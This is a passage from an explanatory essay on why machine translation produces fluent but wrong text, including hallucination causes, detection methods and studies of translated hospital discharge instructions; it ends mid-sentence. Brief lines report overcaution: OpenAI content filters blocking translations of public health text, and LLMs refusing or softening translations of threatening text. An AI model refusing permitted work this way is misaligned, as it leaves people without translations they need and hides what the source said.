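The police would still have made the 2017 arrest if they had relied on a human interpreter who understood both languages but misread the caption by one letter, because the translation would still have been a threat. A machine that always translated correctly would harm no one, even if it didn't understand either language in any sense.

The paper's argument about translation depends only on the claims that a translation can read well and be wrong, and that a reader who can't check it will tend to believe it. It doesn't depend on the claim that models lack meaning. Their lack of an intention to communicate matters even less here than elsewhere in the paper, since translators aren't supposed to add a message of their own.

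The critics' strongest argument is that the claim about meaning could still explain why the errors happen and give a reason to expect more of them. An interpreter who understood the caption might have wondered why a man with a cup of coffee was threatening people, and checked the word again. If models can never do anything like this, some errors will remain however large the models get.

*Against LLM Reductionism* points out that although developers train these models mostly to predict the next piece of text, nobody knows whether that describes how they work, or which abilities such training can produce. A record of who is where and who knows what makes it easier to predict how a story continues, so training on prediction could produce such a record even though the model is trained only on text.

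*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a blog post, goes into more detail, separating seven claims that people make with the phrase and judging each one. It rejects the claim that models are just tables of which word follows which, because they form internal representations that work well beyond the training data. It considers the claim that their apparent reasoning is brittle and will collapse on unfamiliar material badly weakened. As evidence, it cites research in which some models developed partly coherent internal representations of the subjects they reason about, as well as models' expert-level work in contest and research mathematics.

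That last point is awkward for Bender and Koller. A commenter on the post recalls that they thought completing "Three plus five equals" correctly was beyond "any pure LM". The word "pure" may exclude current models, which are trained further after learning to predict text. But their 2020 theory ruled out simple addition, so it is a poor guide to the limits of machine translation.

The post is less fair when it treats the paper's definition as a description of the old word-by-word models. Bender and colleagues explicitly contrast those models with newer ones, which is why they worry about coherence over whole paragraphs.

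Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, is blunter and treats the Stochastic Parrots paper as two papers. Gyges considers its concerns about the ethics of training and using AI valid, but its claim about meaning either irrelevant or completely wrong. The paragraph on translation can be grouped with the ethical concerns.

### Bender's replies

Bender still defends the claim about meaning. In a public debate in March 2025, which the Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) summarises, she argued that a chatbot's text makes sense only because its readers make sense of it. Understanding, she said, involves context and cues from the speaker as well as words. She thinks the claim that models understand is extraordinary and needs extraordinary evidence, and that the data that could help test it should not be hidden. Without that data, good answers may show only how closely a model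 fits its training text.

The demand for open data is fair, and it applies to translation, where a system may do well on a test passage because the published translation was in its training data. The rest of the reply has become harder to defend, because fitting the training data is a weak explanation for a proof that nobody had written before.

Her other defence is that the meaning isn't in the text at all. In the 2026 lecture she distinguished what a sentence means from what a speaker means by uttering it, as in the umbrella example. If meaning belongs to people who are communicating, no ability a model displays could show that it has any. This protects the claim from counterexamples, but the claim then no longer predicts anything about how well models translate, including how often they turn a greeting into a threat.

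Bender and Mitchell both returned to the metaphor in 2026, Bender in a post called *Stochastic Parrots: Frequently Unasked Questions*. According to *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, Mitchell's post distinguishes language models from the larger "AI systems" built around them, and does not count those systems as stochastic parrots. A translation app is such a system. It may contain a language model, along with any filters, checks and warnings the company adds, and people can ask the company to add more.

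Salvaggio (2026), a sympathetic reader who went through the definition sentence by sentence, also doubts parts of it. He had most trouble with the claim that a language model's text isn't grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Companies now have people rate their models' answers and train the models towards the ones people prefer, which fits the text to an imagined reader. He also thinks it too simple to say that the training data never included anyone sharing thoughts with a listener, since much of the web is people doing that. In his view, the data lacks the intention behind the words.

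Salvaggio uses the phrase more narrowly, for systems that produce fluent text with no informed intention and without accountability. Accountability is also the part of the argument that *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* accepts. The post argues that a model can't commit itself to a claim or answer for it, however much its abilities improve, because of the standing society gives to models. It adds that this doesn't show that models can't reason. The man in Beitar Illit needed someone other than himself to answer for the mistranslated words "attack them", and it would have made no difference to him whether the software understood Arabic.

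Bender's opponent in the 2025 debate, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, borrowed the paper's image and said that understanding is in the eye of the beholder. He regards understanding as a continuum, and suggested asking whether a chatbot has helped people understand more, rather than whether it understands. This test is sensible for a mathematical explanation, which a reader can work through and check. It fails for a translation from a language the reader doesn't know, because a fluent mistranslation also leaves the reader feeling better informed. The officers who read the builder's post in Hebrew translation would have said that the software had helped them understand it.

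## How translation systems produce fluent text that the source does not support

Each time a neural translation system adds a word, it gives every word in its vocabulary a probability, based on the source text and the words already written. The probability of a whole translation is the product of the probabilities of its words:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) × …

Here x is the source text, and y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on are the words of the translation y. The system searches for the most probable translation. The formula doesn't measure whether a translation is correct, so the system ranks a wrong translation above a correct one whenever the wrong one is more probable.

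### A worked example

Suppose a Spanish-speaking nurse writes *El paciente es alérgico a la cefazolina*, "The patient is allergic to cefazolin." Cefazolin is an antibiotic that surgeons often use, but English text mentions penicillin allergies far more often. The system has written "The patient is allergic to" and has to choose the next word. To keep the arithmetic short, this example uses only three candidates and invented numbers.

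In the English text that the system learned from, 60% of such sentences continue with "penicillin", 39% with "aspirin" and 1% with "cefazolin". If the nurse spells the Spanish word correctly, it multiplies the odds of "cefazolin" over each of the others by 900, which easily makes up for the rarity of the English word. If the nurse writes *sefasolina*, the system doesn't recognise the word, and its letters multiply those odds by only 20.

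| Next word | Judging by the English alone | With *cefazolina* | With *sefasolina* |
|---|---|---|---|
| penicillin | 60% | 6% | 50% |
| aspirin | 39% | 4% | 33% |
| cefazolin | 1% | 90% | 17% |

The last two columns come from multiplying cefazolin's 1% by 900 or by 20, leaving the other two percentages unchanged, and rescaling each column to total 100%. If the first five words have a combined probability of 0.72, then with the misspelt note the penicillin sentence has a probability of 0.72 × 0.50 = 0.36 and the correct sentence has a probability of 0.72 × 0.17 = 0.12.

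The misspelt word was still good evidence for cefazolin, but not enough to outweigh how rarely "cefazolin" appears in English. The system writes "The patient is allergic to penicillin", and a surgeon who reads that may well choose cefazolin instead. Each word the system writes depends on the ones before it, so later text is also more likely to agree with the mistake.

Phrase-based systems kept the two kinds of evidence separate. A neural network calculates only the final percentages, so the split is a way to think about its output but doesn't describe how it works.

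### Why the source can count for too little

Unfamiliar words are the simplest cause. A neural system has a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces, and it cuts any other word into pieces from that list. *Sefasolina* might become *se*, *fas* and *olina*, which also occur in many words unrelated to antibiotics. In Koehn and Knowles's example, a neural system translated another unfamiliar word, the German verb *einkesselte*, as "stabbed".

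In 2018, Lee and colleagues found that small changes to a source sentence, such as a spelling mistake, could turn a good translation into a hallucinated one. Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, repeated the test on larger systems. They misspelt words, changed capital letters or added a common word at the start of English sentences, then translated the sentences into 31 languages with ChatGPT and with M2M-100, a family of neural systems that covers 100 languages. In the best-resourced languages these changes almost never caused hallucinations, and even in low-resource languages the average rate was at most 0.3%. But the quality of a system's translation of the original sentence barely predicted whether it would hallucinate on the altered one.

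Dialect words cause similar trouble. Sylheti, a dialect of Bangla, has about 11 million speakers but very little digital text. Prama, Danforth and Dodds (2025), in *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting*, tested five LLMs on translation between Sylheti and standard Bangla. When the models wrote Sylheti, they kept replacing its words for "girl", "boy" and "father" with forms closer to standard Bangla, which are much more common in their training text. Scores rose for all five models, in both directions, when the prompts included grammar rules and a dictionary, so missing information was at least part of the problem. Many of these substitutions would sound wrong to a Sylheti speaker without changing the meaning. The caption that led to the 2017 arrest was also colloquial, but its mistranslation did change the meaning.

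A second cause is bad training data. Developers collect most sentence pairs automatically from the web, and some don't match. If the same English sentence is paired with many unrelated German ones, the system learns to treat it as a likely translation of any German sentence. Raunak and colleagues tested this in 2021 by adding noise to the training data, and suggested that the most extreme hallucinated translations were exact copies of training sentences.

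Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, checked this without adding any noise. They trained a German-to-English system on ordinary data, had it translate about 1.3 million other sentences, and picked out 3,415 translations that were likely to be bad. Professional translators found that 60% of these were correct and 294 were hallucinated. In one, a complaint that bus and underground tickets cost too much in Stockholm became "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Of the 44 different translations that had nothing to do with their source, 4 were exact copies of training sentences, and the others contained long stretches that were common in the training data.

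One of the 44 was "The staff were very friendly and helpful." Vasileva and Sim (2026) reused the data in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* and found this sentence 104 times. The examples were real output, although the repetition made Vasileva and Sim suspect that they were artificial. The more likely explanation is that the training data contained many hotel reviews.

Bad data can also make the output offensive. In the 2023 study, more than 1 in 8 hallucinated translations into Tamil contained abusive or obscene words. Different models produced the same abusive text for unrelated sources, and the researchers found exact matches for this text in the web data used to build the training set.

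The third cause is a mismatch between training and use, as when Koehn and Knowles gave film subtitles to a system trained on the Koran. This matters less for systems trained on a wide range of text. M2M-100, trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs, hallucinated no more on medical text about COVID-19 than on Wikipedia articles. In low-resource languages, its largest version hallucinated on 0.6% of the medical sentences and 1.0% of the Wikipedia ones. However, training on more subjects does little to improve translation for languages that barely appear in the training data.

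Some systems rely too little on the source. In the 2023 study, Guerreiro and colleagues used software that traces how much each output word depends on the source and how much on the output words before it. The M2M-100 systems relied on the source less for low-resource languages, and less when translating out of English than into it. Between English and low-resource languages, the systems hallucinated on an average of 11% to 15% of sentences, depending on the version. A few languages with very high rates raised that average, and the median rate was 1% to 3%.

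A system's design can change this. SMaLL100, a much smaller system trained partly to imitate the largest M2M-100, hallucinated on only 2.4% of the same sentences. It has a full-sized component for reading the source but a smaller one for writing the translation, and its developers trained it on equal amounts of text for every language pair. Guerreiro and colleagues think both choices helped. But its translations were not necessarily better overall, since a system can stay close to the source and still mistranslate it.

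The last cause is ambiguity that a single sentence can't resolve. If a system gives "he hit her" 55% and "she hit him" 45% as translations of *le pegó*, it will write "he hit her" every time, and the reader won't learn that the other reading was almost as likely. With some languages, systems have to guess like this constantly. Obeysekara and Jayatilleke (2026) point out in *Fact over Fiction* that colloquial Sinhala routinely leaves out subjects and pronouns that English requires, so a system has to supply them. More training on isolated sentences can't fix this, because the missing fact isn't in the sentence.

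### What changed with large language models

An LLM uses the same formula, but x includes an instruction such as "Translate this into Japanese" as well as the source text, so the model can fail to follow either one. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, its failures differed from those of the older systems. It wrote in the wrong language, kept writing after the translation should have ended, or replied that it couldn't translate the sentence. Most of these failures disappeared when the researchers ran the same request again.

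The classification in *Challenging Multilingual LLMs* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) separates instruction detachment, where the output ignores the request, from source detachment, where the output is in the right language but contains something the source doesn't support. Each has two forms.

| Kind of failure | Example from Wu and colleagues | Would someone who reads only the translation notice? |
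|---|---|---|
| Instruction detachment: not translated | An English message meant for Chinese readers comes back as reworded English | Yes |
| Instruction detachment: wrong language | A line about small arms comes out in Chinese instead of Japanese | Yes |
| Source detachment: repetition | A correct sentence about a hotel ends in one Chinese character, over and over | Yes |
| Source detachment: invented addition | "So I got a Sky Q Mini Box for upstairs" gains the words "on Tmall" in Chinese | Probably not |

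Sky Q is a British television service, and Tmall is a Chinese shopping site. The writer never said where the box came from. Presumably Chinese text about buying gadgets mentions Tmall so often that the phrase was a likely continuation, just as "penicillin" is after "allergic to".

Vasileva and Sim, who work for a translation company, call the smallest additions "minimally detached". In their examples, one Italian translation described "a view of the sea" as breathtaking, and another described a "large, color screen" as bright. Such words are common in holiday and product advertisements. In a Dutch translation of a political text, the "its" in "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" became "North Korea's". The guess may well have been right, but the original didn't name a country, and a diplomat might have had a reason to leave it out.

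Adding information that the source does not state can also be good translation. Vasileva and Sim saw LLMs expand "NSW" to New South Wales for Italian readers, and turn "Al's was around the corner" into a sentence about Al's shop. A human translator would often do the same. Readers who see only the Italian cannot tell a helpful explanation from an invented detail.

LLMs can also refuse to translate. Vasileva and Sim found refusals for obscene, threatening and copyrighted text, and in one case the model offered to translate a politer version. Readers can see a refusal, but they can't tell from a polite translation that the source was a threat.

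Wu and colleagues also found that the rate of hallucinated translations varied with text length. It was highest for texts under 50 characters, at about 0.24%, and lowest for texts of 100 to 499 characters, then rose again for longer texts. They suggest that very short texts give a model too little context and that models lose track of very long ones.

They also suspect reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding outputs that score well, such as correct answers to mathematics problems. These rewards do not necessarily discourage a model from switching languages. DeepSeek-V3 sometimes slipped into the wrong language, but DeepSeek-R1, which its developer built from V3 with reinforcement learning, did so far more in some languages, with a failure figure of 87.9% for Vietnamese. The theory is plausible, but this compares only one pair of models, on sentences chosen for their difficulty.

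### How often it happens

Wu and colleagues had four commercial LLMs, one each from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Alibaba, translate about 4 million English sentences into 11 well-resourced languages, which produced about 16 million translations. Three other LLMs judged each translation, and professional linguists reviewed only those that at least two of the three flagged. The linguists confirmed 5,435 cases, or about 1 in 3,000 translations.

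Those cases became a benchmark called HalloMTBench. When 17 LLMs translated the same source sentences, the best hallucinated on about 33% and the worst on 84%. These rates apply only to sentences on which a model had already failed. The chance that an LLM will hallucinate on an ordinary sentence is about a thousand times lower than 33%. The ranking of models needs some caution because two of the three best, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were also judges.

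The figure of 1 in 3,000 is too low as a rate of fluent mistranslation. The judges looked only for the four kinds of failure in the table above, so they would not have flagged a dropped negation, a wrong dose or a missing clause. The linguists saw only what the judges had flagged, so the count leaves out anything the judges missed. All the languages were well-resourced, and even among these the rate was about 1 in 1,400 translations for Portuguese (1,025 confirmed cases) and 1 in 29,000 for Chinese (51 cases).

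However, it includes many failures that would not mislead anyone. About two-thirds of the failures by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash were in the wrong language, which a reader would spot. The failures by Alibaba's Qwen3-Max were more worrying because 69% of them were invented additions.

WMT, the annual machine translation competition, is a large source of data on ordinary errors in recent systems. Its annotators score translations out of 100. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) reused 25,824 translations that people had scored in 2025, covering seven language pairs. The best-rated translation of each paragraph averaged 94, with Icelandic lowest at 83. These scores aren't error rates, and a single system would average less because they come from the best of many systems' attempts.

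The annotators probably miss a lot. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compared WMT's assessors with highly skilled professional translators. The professionals found 90% of the errors the assessors had marked, but the assessors found only 21% of the errors the professionals had marked, and many of those they missed were subtle. Experts also disagree about which words are wrong. In *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026), agreement on this between rounds of human annotation reached at most 0.51, where 1 is perfect overlap. Any precise error rate for a current system therefore depends heavily on who marked the errors.

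*From Outliers to Errors* (Metzger, Phophichit and Dhammahaso, 2026) tested four leading LLMs, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, on translating Theravada Buddhist scriptures from Pali into English. The researchers measured how far each machine translation strayed from three respected human translations, relative to how much those three differed from each other. Of 6,800 machine translations, 1,203 strayed by more than 1.5 times the usual difference between the human ones. A panel of LLM judges, which the researchers had checked against 300 of their own verdicts, then examined those 1,203.

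Among the milder outliers, between 1.5 and 2 times the human difference, about 80% were valid alternatives and 7.9% had a major error. Above 3 times, 51.6% had a major error. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the lowest rate of major errors among its flagged translations, though Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were too close to separate from it. xAI's Grok 4.3 had the highest rate, at 27.6%. The main kinds of major error were omissions, wrong doctrinal terms, actions attributed to the wrong person, invented additions and reversed negation.

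These rates, like HalloMTBench's, apply only to passages that already looked suspicious. The models also worked with little or no step-by-step reasoning and without the surrounding text, so they might do better in normal use. But their errors are much the same as those of older systems, and in 2026 still include a missing "not".

### Medical and crisis text in low-resource languages

During an epidemic, health workers may need to warn people in languages that few health workers speak. In May and June 2026, Bansal, Lewis and colleagues tested commercial systems on sentences about the COVID-19 pandemic in 36 languages for *Is Machine Translation Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026). The systems were Google Translate, Microsoft Translator, three GPT models including GPT-5.4, and smaller Gemini and Claude models. The researchers called a system usable if its output overlapped enough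 with a human translation on two standard scores, one based on words and the other mostly on letter sequences.

| Group of languages | Into English | From English |
|---|---|---|
| Widely used global or regional languages, such as Spanish, Arabic and Swahili | Usable | Usable |
| Other large Asian languages, such as Tamil and Urdu | Usable | Usable for Malay, Burmese and Tagalog, borderline for the rest |
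| Languages that aid organisations most needed, many of them African, such as Dinka and Somali | Usable for about half | Usable only for Khmer and Lingala |

These results are for the best system in each language. The third group matters most for epidemics, which made up 32% of natural disasters in Africa between 1995 and 2022 and at most 6% on any other continent. Translation out of English, the direction needed to warn people, is also worst for this group.

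A translation into or from a supported language isn't necessarily safe to send. By 2025 Google or Microsoft supported every language in the study, but Bansal and colleagues found extremely low scores for some of them, which they took as a sign that the LLMs were hallucinating. For every request for Kurmanji Kurdish, GPT-5.4 and Gemini produced Sorani, a different variety of Kurdish. Quality also changes without notice. Google's score for Somali into English fell from 57.5 in 2023 to 37.1 in 2025, then recovered to 59.4 in 2026. A clinic that tested the service in 2023 would have had no reason to expect the drop.

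The scores measure overlap, so a translation that dropped one "not" would lose very few points, and a "usable" translation can still contain critical errors. The cut-offs are rules of thumb, although a small human evaluation broadly supported them. The LLMs tested didn't include the strongest models available later in 2026, which may do better.

This fits the 2023 finding that medical text was no more prone to hallucinated translations than Wikipedia. For most of these languages, the language itself is a bigger problem than the subject matter. The next section covers studies of real hospital text, which measure harm directly.

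### What a system's confidence can reveal

The formula suggests a way to catch mistakes. In the worked example, the system gave its choice a probability of 90% when the nurse spelt the drug correctly and only 50% when the nurse didn't. A program can measure the system's confidence in a whole translation by adding up the logarithms of the word probabilities and dividing by the number of words, so that long sentences don't score worse merely for being long. This takes almost no extra computation, because the system has already calculated the probabilities.

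In the 2022 tests on German sentences, this was the best detector of hallucinated translations that didn't need a human translation for comparison. Guerreiro and colleagues found that it did about as well as COMET, which had one. Some more elaborate methods did badly. Earlier researchers had treated attention concentrated on the marker at the end of the source sentence as a sign of hallucination, but nearly all the translations this test flagged were correct. The quality estimation program that Guerreiro and colleagues tried missed almost every translation that was completely unrelated to its source. They think such programs are trained on too few very bad translations.

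Many hallucinated translations were also unstable. The researchers generated ten alternatives for each flagged sentence by randomly switching off parts of the network, then had the quality estimation program choose among them. Although the program was poor at spotting severe errors, its choices raised the share of correct translations from 33% to 85% and cut the number of hallucinated translations to about a third of what it had been.

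A system's confidence fails as a sign of accuracy when one answer is far more common than the others in the target language. Suppose that 98% of English sentences beginning "The patient is allergic to" continued with "penicillin", and 1% each with "aspirin" and "cefazolin". If the misspelt Spanish word favoured "cefazolin" by the same 20 to 1, the system would write the wrong drug, "penicillin", with a probability of 82%, which is higher than before.

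Obeysekara and Jayatilleke argue that this happens in low-resource languages. They trained a separate detector on English translations from Sinhala that they had deliberately corrupted, for instance by swapping names or changing numbers. The detector did use the source, since it flagged only 4.5% of good translations when they were paired with their own Sinhala sentence, but all of them when they were paired with a different one. When run on translations of 1,485 sentences by eight neural systems, it flagged 51 from the best system and 433 from the worst.

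Low confidence and the detector's warnings overlapped somewhat in the weaker systems but hardly at all in the strongest, where the system was confident about most of the translations the detector still flagged. If that holds generally, confidence becomes less useful for spotting errors as systems improve. However, nobody checked by hand whether the flagged translations were wrong, and a detector trained on artificial errors raises false alarms over harmless synonyms.

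### What automatic detectors still miss

Quality estimation has improved since 2022, but it can still fail badly. WMT needed reference translations for its 2026 competition in languages for which it had no human ones. Kanojia and colleagues generated up to 26 machine translations of each document and used quality estimation programs to choose the best. In 154 of 3,277 documents, the winner appeared to be in the wrong language. For Kazakh it was 54 out of 198, nearly all of them in fluent Russian, and for Belarusian 63 out of 198, mostly in Ukrainian. (Nine of the 154 were false alarms, because the language checker had mistaken Indonesian for Malay.)

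Comparing the candidates with each other cut the number to 87 but didn't solve the problem, because several translations in the same wrong language matched one another. A simple program that identifies languages removed all the wrong-language translations. Such errors are easy to catch if someone checks for them, but a doctor or aid worker who relies on a translation into Kazakh can't read it, and a high quality score would falsely reassure them.

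Small additions are harder to detect. Vasileva and Sim tried two detectors on 197 Italian translations, 22 of which contained a small invented addition. Their quality estimation model, further trained on artificial examples, raised no false alarms but found only 4 of the 22. A second program looked for runs of two or more Italian words with no counterpart in the English. It found 17 of the additions, but also flagged 59 translations that the annotators had not marked for additions. Most of those were ordinary differences between the languages, such as several Italian words for the English "get". The five additions it missed were all single words, but flagging single words as well raised too many false alarms to be useful.

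Across all error types, the two automatic detectors in *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* found between 33% and 44% of the errors that the skilled translators had marked. That is more than WMT's own assessors found, but still less than half.

A second translation system can catch some of the rest if it is different enough. In 2023, Guerreiro and colleagues took sentences on which one M2M-100 model had hallucinated and translated them with other models in the same family. The other models often corrected endless repetition, but they were much worse at correcting fluent text unrelated to the source, probably because they had all been trained on the same data. ChatGPT and a neural system called NLLB, both from outside the family, did better, especially in low-resource languages. Checking one app against another therefore helps most when the two were trained on different data, which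 users usually can't find out.

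## Machine-translated hospital instructions

Patients leaving hospital usually take home written instructions that list the diagnosis, the medicines to take or stop, the next appointment and the symptoms they should return for. If a patient doesn't read the hospital's language, a clinician can paste the text into a translation program and print the result. Neither of them can check the translation against the original, because each can read only one of the two, and the patient follows the instructions after leaving the hospital.

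Many hospitals keep professionally translated leaflets for common conditions. Instructions that a clinician writes for one patient, such as a note to come to the eye clinic at 8 on Thursday with records from another hospital, are harder to get translated. According to *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021), most American hospitals can get an interpreter on the phone but often cannot order a written translation while the patient waits. Professional translators occasionally return a text within two hours but more commonly need several days, so the instructions may arrive after the patient has finished the medication.

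### Early tests of Google Translate

Two American studies tested Google Translate on emergency-department instructions after its switch to neural networks.

In *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019) ran 100 sets of clinicians' free-text instructions, 647 sentences in all, through Google Translate. Bilingual translators then translated the output back into English so that clinicians could compare it with the original. Human backtranslation is much more trustworthy than running the text through the machine again. Two clinicians judged each sentence, and a third settled disagreements.

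| | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences with accurate content | 92% | 81% |
| Sentences that could cause significant harm | 2% (15) | 8% (50) |
| Medication sentences that could cause significant harm | 6% | 16% |

Each patient receives a whole sheet, so the risk per patient is higher than the risk per sentence. If the harmful sentences fell at random, about 14 of the 100 Spanish sheets and 39 of the Chinese ones would contain at least one. The researchers deliberately picked extra sheets with medication changes, so ordinary sheets may be somewhat safer.

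One clinician had told a patient to "hold the kidney medicine" until they could talk to their kidney doctor. In clinical English, to hold a medicine is to stop taking it for now. In the Chinese translation, this became an instruction to keep taking the medicine, and in the Spanish, to keep it. The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. The Chinese sentence reads as ordinary medical advice, so a patient would have no reason to doubt it.

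Another sheet asked a patient to see the family doctor the next day for refills, and to seek care immediately for confusion, severe stomach pain or vomiting. The Chinese translation moved the warning signs to the front of the sentence and made them the reason to see the family doctor for refills the next day. It kept nearly every word, but a patient with severe pain could reasonably have waited until morning.

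Many errors started with the clinician. Among sentences with a spelling or grammar slip, 41% came out wrong in Chinese, about twice the overall rate. One clinician typed "low back stain" for "strain", and Google accurately translated the typo, so the patient's instructions described a spot on the back. A patient who read English would have guessed what the clinician meant, and a human translator would probably have asked.

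Taira and colleagues tested more languages but less text. They took 20 phrases that emergency staff often write, translated them into seven languages, and asked 20 bilingual volunteers from outside health care to explain in English what each translation meant. The researchers scored severity but did not report what share of sentences could cause harm.

| Language | Volunteers | Translations that kept the meaning |
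|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 5 | 94% |
| Tagalog | 4 | 90% |
| Korean | 2 | 83% |
| Chinese | 3 | 82% |
| Vietnamese | 2 | 78% |
| Farsi | 2 | 68% |
| Armenian | 2 | 55% |

The Spanish and Chinese figures nearly match those of Khoong and colleagues, although the judges were quite different. The Armenian figure of 55% is imprecise because it comes from two volunteers reading the same 20 phrases, but a better sample seems unlikely to have produced a reassuring figure. The volunteers had lived in the United States for 23 years on average and knew English well, which may have helped them work out bad translations that a recent arrival would not have understood.

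Some errors would make any reader suspicious, such as the Armenian translation of "ibuprofen" as "anti-tank missile". A subtler error was more dangerous. The English instructions said that the patient's Coumadin level was too high and that they should take no more until the doctor had reviewed the results. Coumadin is a brand of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots and can cause serious bleeding if there is too much in the blood. The Chinese translation replaced "Coumadin" with "soybean" in both statements. This is odd but not absurd, since doctors do give people on warfarin advice about food. A patient who believed it would stop eating soybeans and keep taking warfarin.

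Fluency was a poor guide to which language was translated more accurately. The volunteers rated the Armenian translations 3.7 out of 5 for fluency and the Farsi ones 3.1, yet more of the Farsi translations kept their meaning.

### Machine against professional translators

Neither of these studies compared Google with a human translator, so neither could show how many errors a patient would have faced with a human translation. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) compared machine and professional translation at Seattle Children's Hospital in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions*. They divided 34 instructions that the hospital had issued into 148 sections of roughly 30 to 80 words, and had both professionals and Microsoft's neural translator translate them into four languages. Other professional translators then scored each translated section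 without knowing who or what had produced it. The table gives the share of sections with an error serious enough to delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

| Language | Machine, by section | Professional, by section | Machine, by whole instruction | Professional, by whole instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
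| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

In Spanish, the machine translations were about as safe as the professional ones. Each had serious errors in 10 of the 148 sections. The machine's errors were spread over 8 instructions and the professionals' over 4, but a gap that size could easily be chance. In the other three languages, the machine translations were much worse.

Even among the professionals' Chinese instructions, more than half had at least one serious error. The raters were also professional translators, who may judge their peers severely, and the scale counted an unintelligible word in a list of warning signs as a delay to care. These percentages therefore can't be compared with the 8% that Khoong and colleagues found for Chinese, which came from clinicians judging single sentences. The gap between machine and human translations is more useful, because the same person scored both versions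 of each instruction.

The judges also scored the machine translations lower for fluency than for adequacy in every language. The fluency score for Somali was 2.1 out of 5, so a parent would probably see that something had gone wrong, though not what the sheet should have said. Other errors were less visible. An asthma plan told a child who felt unwell to take the rescue medicine and the regular medicines listed below. One translation kept only "I do not feel good", leaving out the instruction to take the medicines.

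The hospital's choice of software may have made its translations somewhat less accurate. Its informatics leaders chose a neural translator over a large language model because they feared hallucinations, and the language staff also preferred the neural translator's output in a small trial. The hospital then tried to improve the translator with its own translated leaflets, but this helped only in Vietnamese. The vendor offered no such option for Somali, where the translations most needed improvement.

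### What large language models have changed

Studies of LLMs on the same kind of text are mostly encouraging for widely used languages. *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (Kong, Fernandez, Khoong and colleagues, 2025) repeated the sentence-by-sentence test with ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate. Both tools translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. Google had managed 81% in Chinese six years earlier. A 2026 review, *Beyond translation*, reports lower accuracy in Russian, about 89% for ChatGPT-4 and 80% for Google, with potentially harmful errors in up to 6% of instruction sets.

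Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, compared ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate on four sets of instructions that emergency physicians had adapted from real ones. Hospital medical translators scored the Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese translations. ChatGPT-4 averaged 3.8 out of 5, Copilot 3.6 and Google Translate 3.5, and the only clear difference was in Albanian, where ChatGPT-4 scored higher than Google Translate. The translators found five potentially harmful errors in the Copilot and Google translations and none in ChatGPT-4's.

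Finding no errors in four short texts per language is weak evidence that a translation tool is safe. Even if one translation in ten contained a harmful error, a tool would produce twelve translations without any harmful errors about 28% of the time.

In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions*, a January 2026 pilot, interpreters reviewed Spanish translations by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and found them clinically acceptable, flagging one case for a word that varies between Spanish-speaking countries. The discussion suggests putting the patient's nationality or dialect in the prompt, which is easy with an LLM but hard with an older system. It also cites a paediatric study of 20 instructions in which GPT-4o did about as well as interpreters.

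Newer systems still translate some languages worse than others. HealthDay's *Machine translations similar to professionals for Spanish, Portuguese* (2024) describes a test on 20 standard paediatric instructions, in which ChatGPT-4 and Google matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but had considerable shortcomings in Haitian Creole. When Bansal and colleagues tested newer models on pandemic text in 2026, LLMs were adequate for the major languages but rarely the best choice, and they did much worse than Google's dedicated translator in low-resource ones. OpenAI's content filters also blocked some of the GPT models' translations, although the text was public health information. Microsoft's scores for translation into Somali, already the weak point in Seattle, fell sharply between 2025 and 2026.

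Clinical studies trail the software by a year or more. Wu and colleagues tested the public versions of the tools from September 2024, and today's models are considerably stronger. They probably make fewer of these errors, but a hospital that wants to know how many will have to test the version it plans to use in each language it needs.

### The errors that remain

The newer studies still turned up several kinds of error.

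| Kind of error | English | What the patient reads | System and language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | Fetal heart rate | Heart rate | ChatGPT-4, Albanian |
| Wrong sense of a common word | Dates (in a sheet about bleeding in pregnancy) | Appointments | Google, Albanian |
| Wrong technical term | Make sure the nasogastric tube is in the right place before each feeding | Make sure the test tube is in the right place | Microsoft, or a professional, in one of four languages |
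| Untranslated abbreviation | PCP | PCP | Google, Portuguese and Albanian |

A nasogastric tube carries food through the nose to the stomach, and a PCP is a primary care physician, the doctor the patient is supposed to call. Martos and colleagues take the tube example from their scoring guide and don't name a translator or language for it. The omission in the first row is the smallest of these errors and perhaps the hardest to see. A pregnant patient reading that translation would think the result was about her own heart.

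Translating a drug name can cause problems even when the translation is correct. The translators working with Wu and colleagues objected to all three tools translating medicine names into Portuguese or Albanian, because patients have to find the medicine by name in an American pharmacy.

None of these errors involves a number. Doses can go wrong too, as in the case of μ turned into milli that the medical translator Carol Bereuter described to the BBC, according to Colliander. Suppose a sheet reads "Take 50 μg of levothyroxine every morning." Levothyroxine replaces a missing thyroid hormone, and 50 micrograms is a common daily dose. The patient's version reads, in faultless prose, "Take 50 mg of levothyroxine every morning." A milligram is 1,000 micrograms, so the instruction is now for

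50 mg = 50 × 1,000 μg = 50,000 μg,

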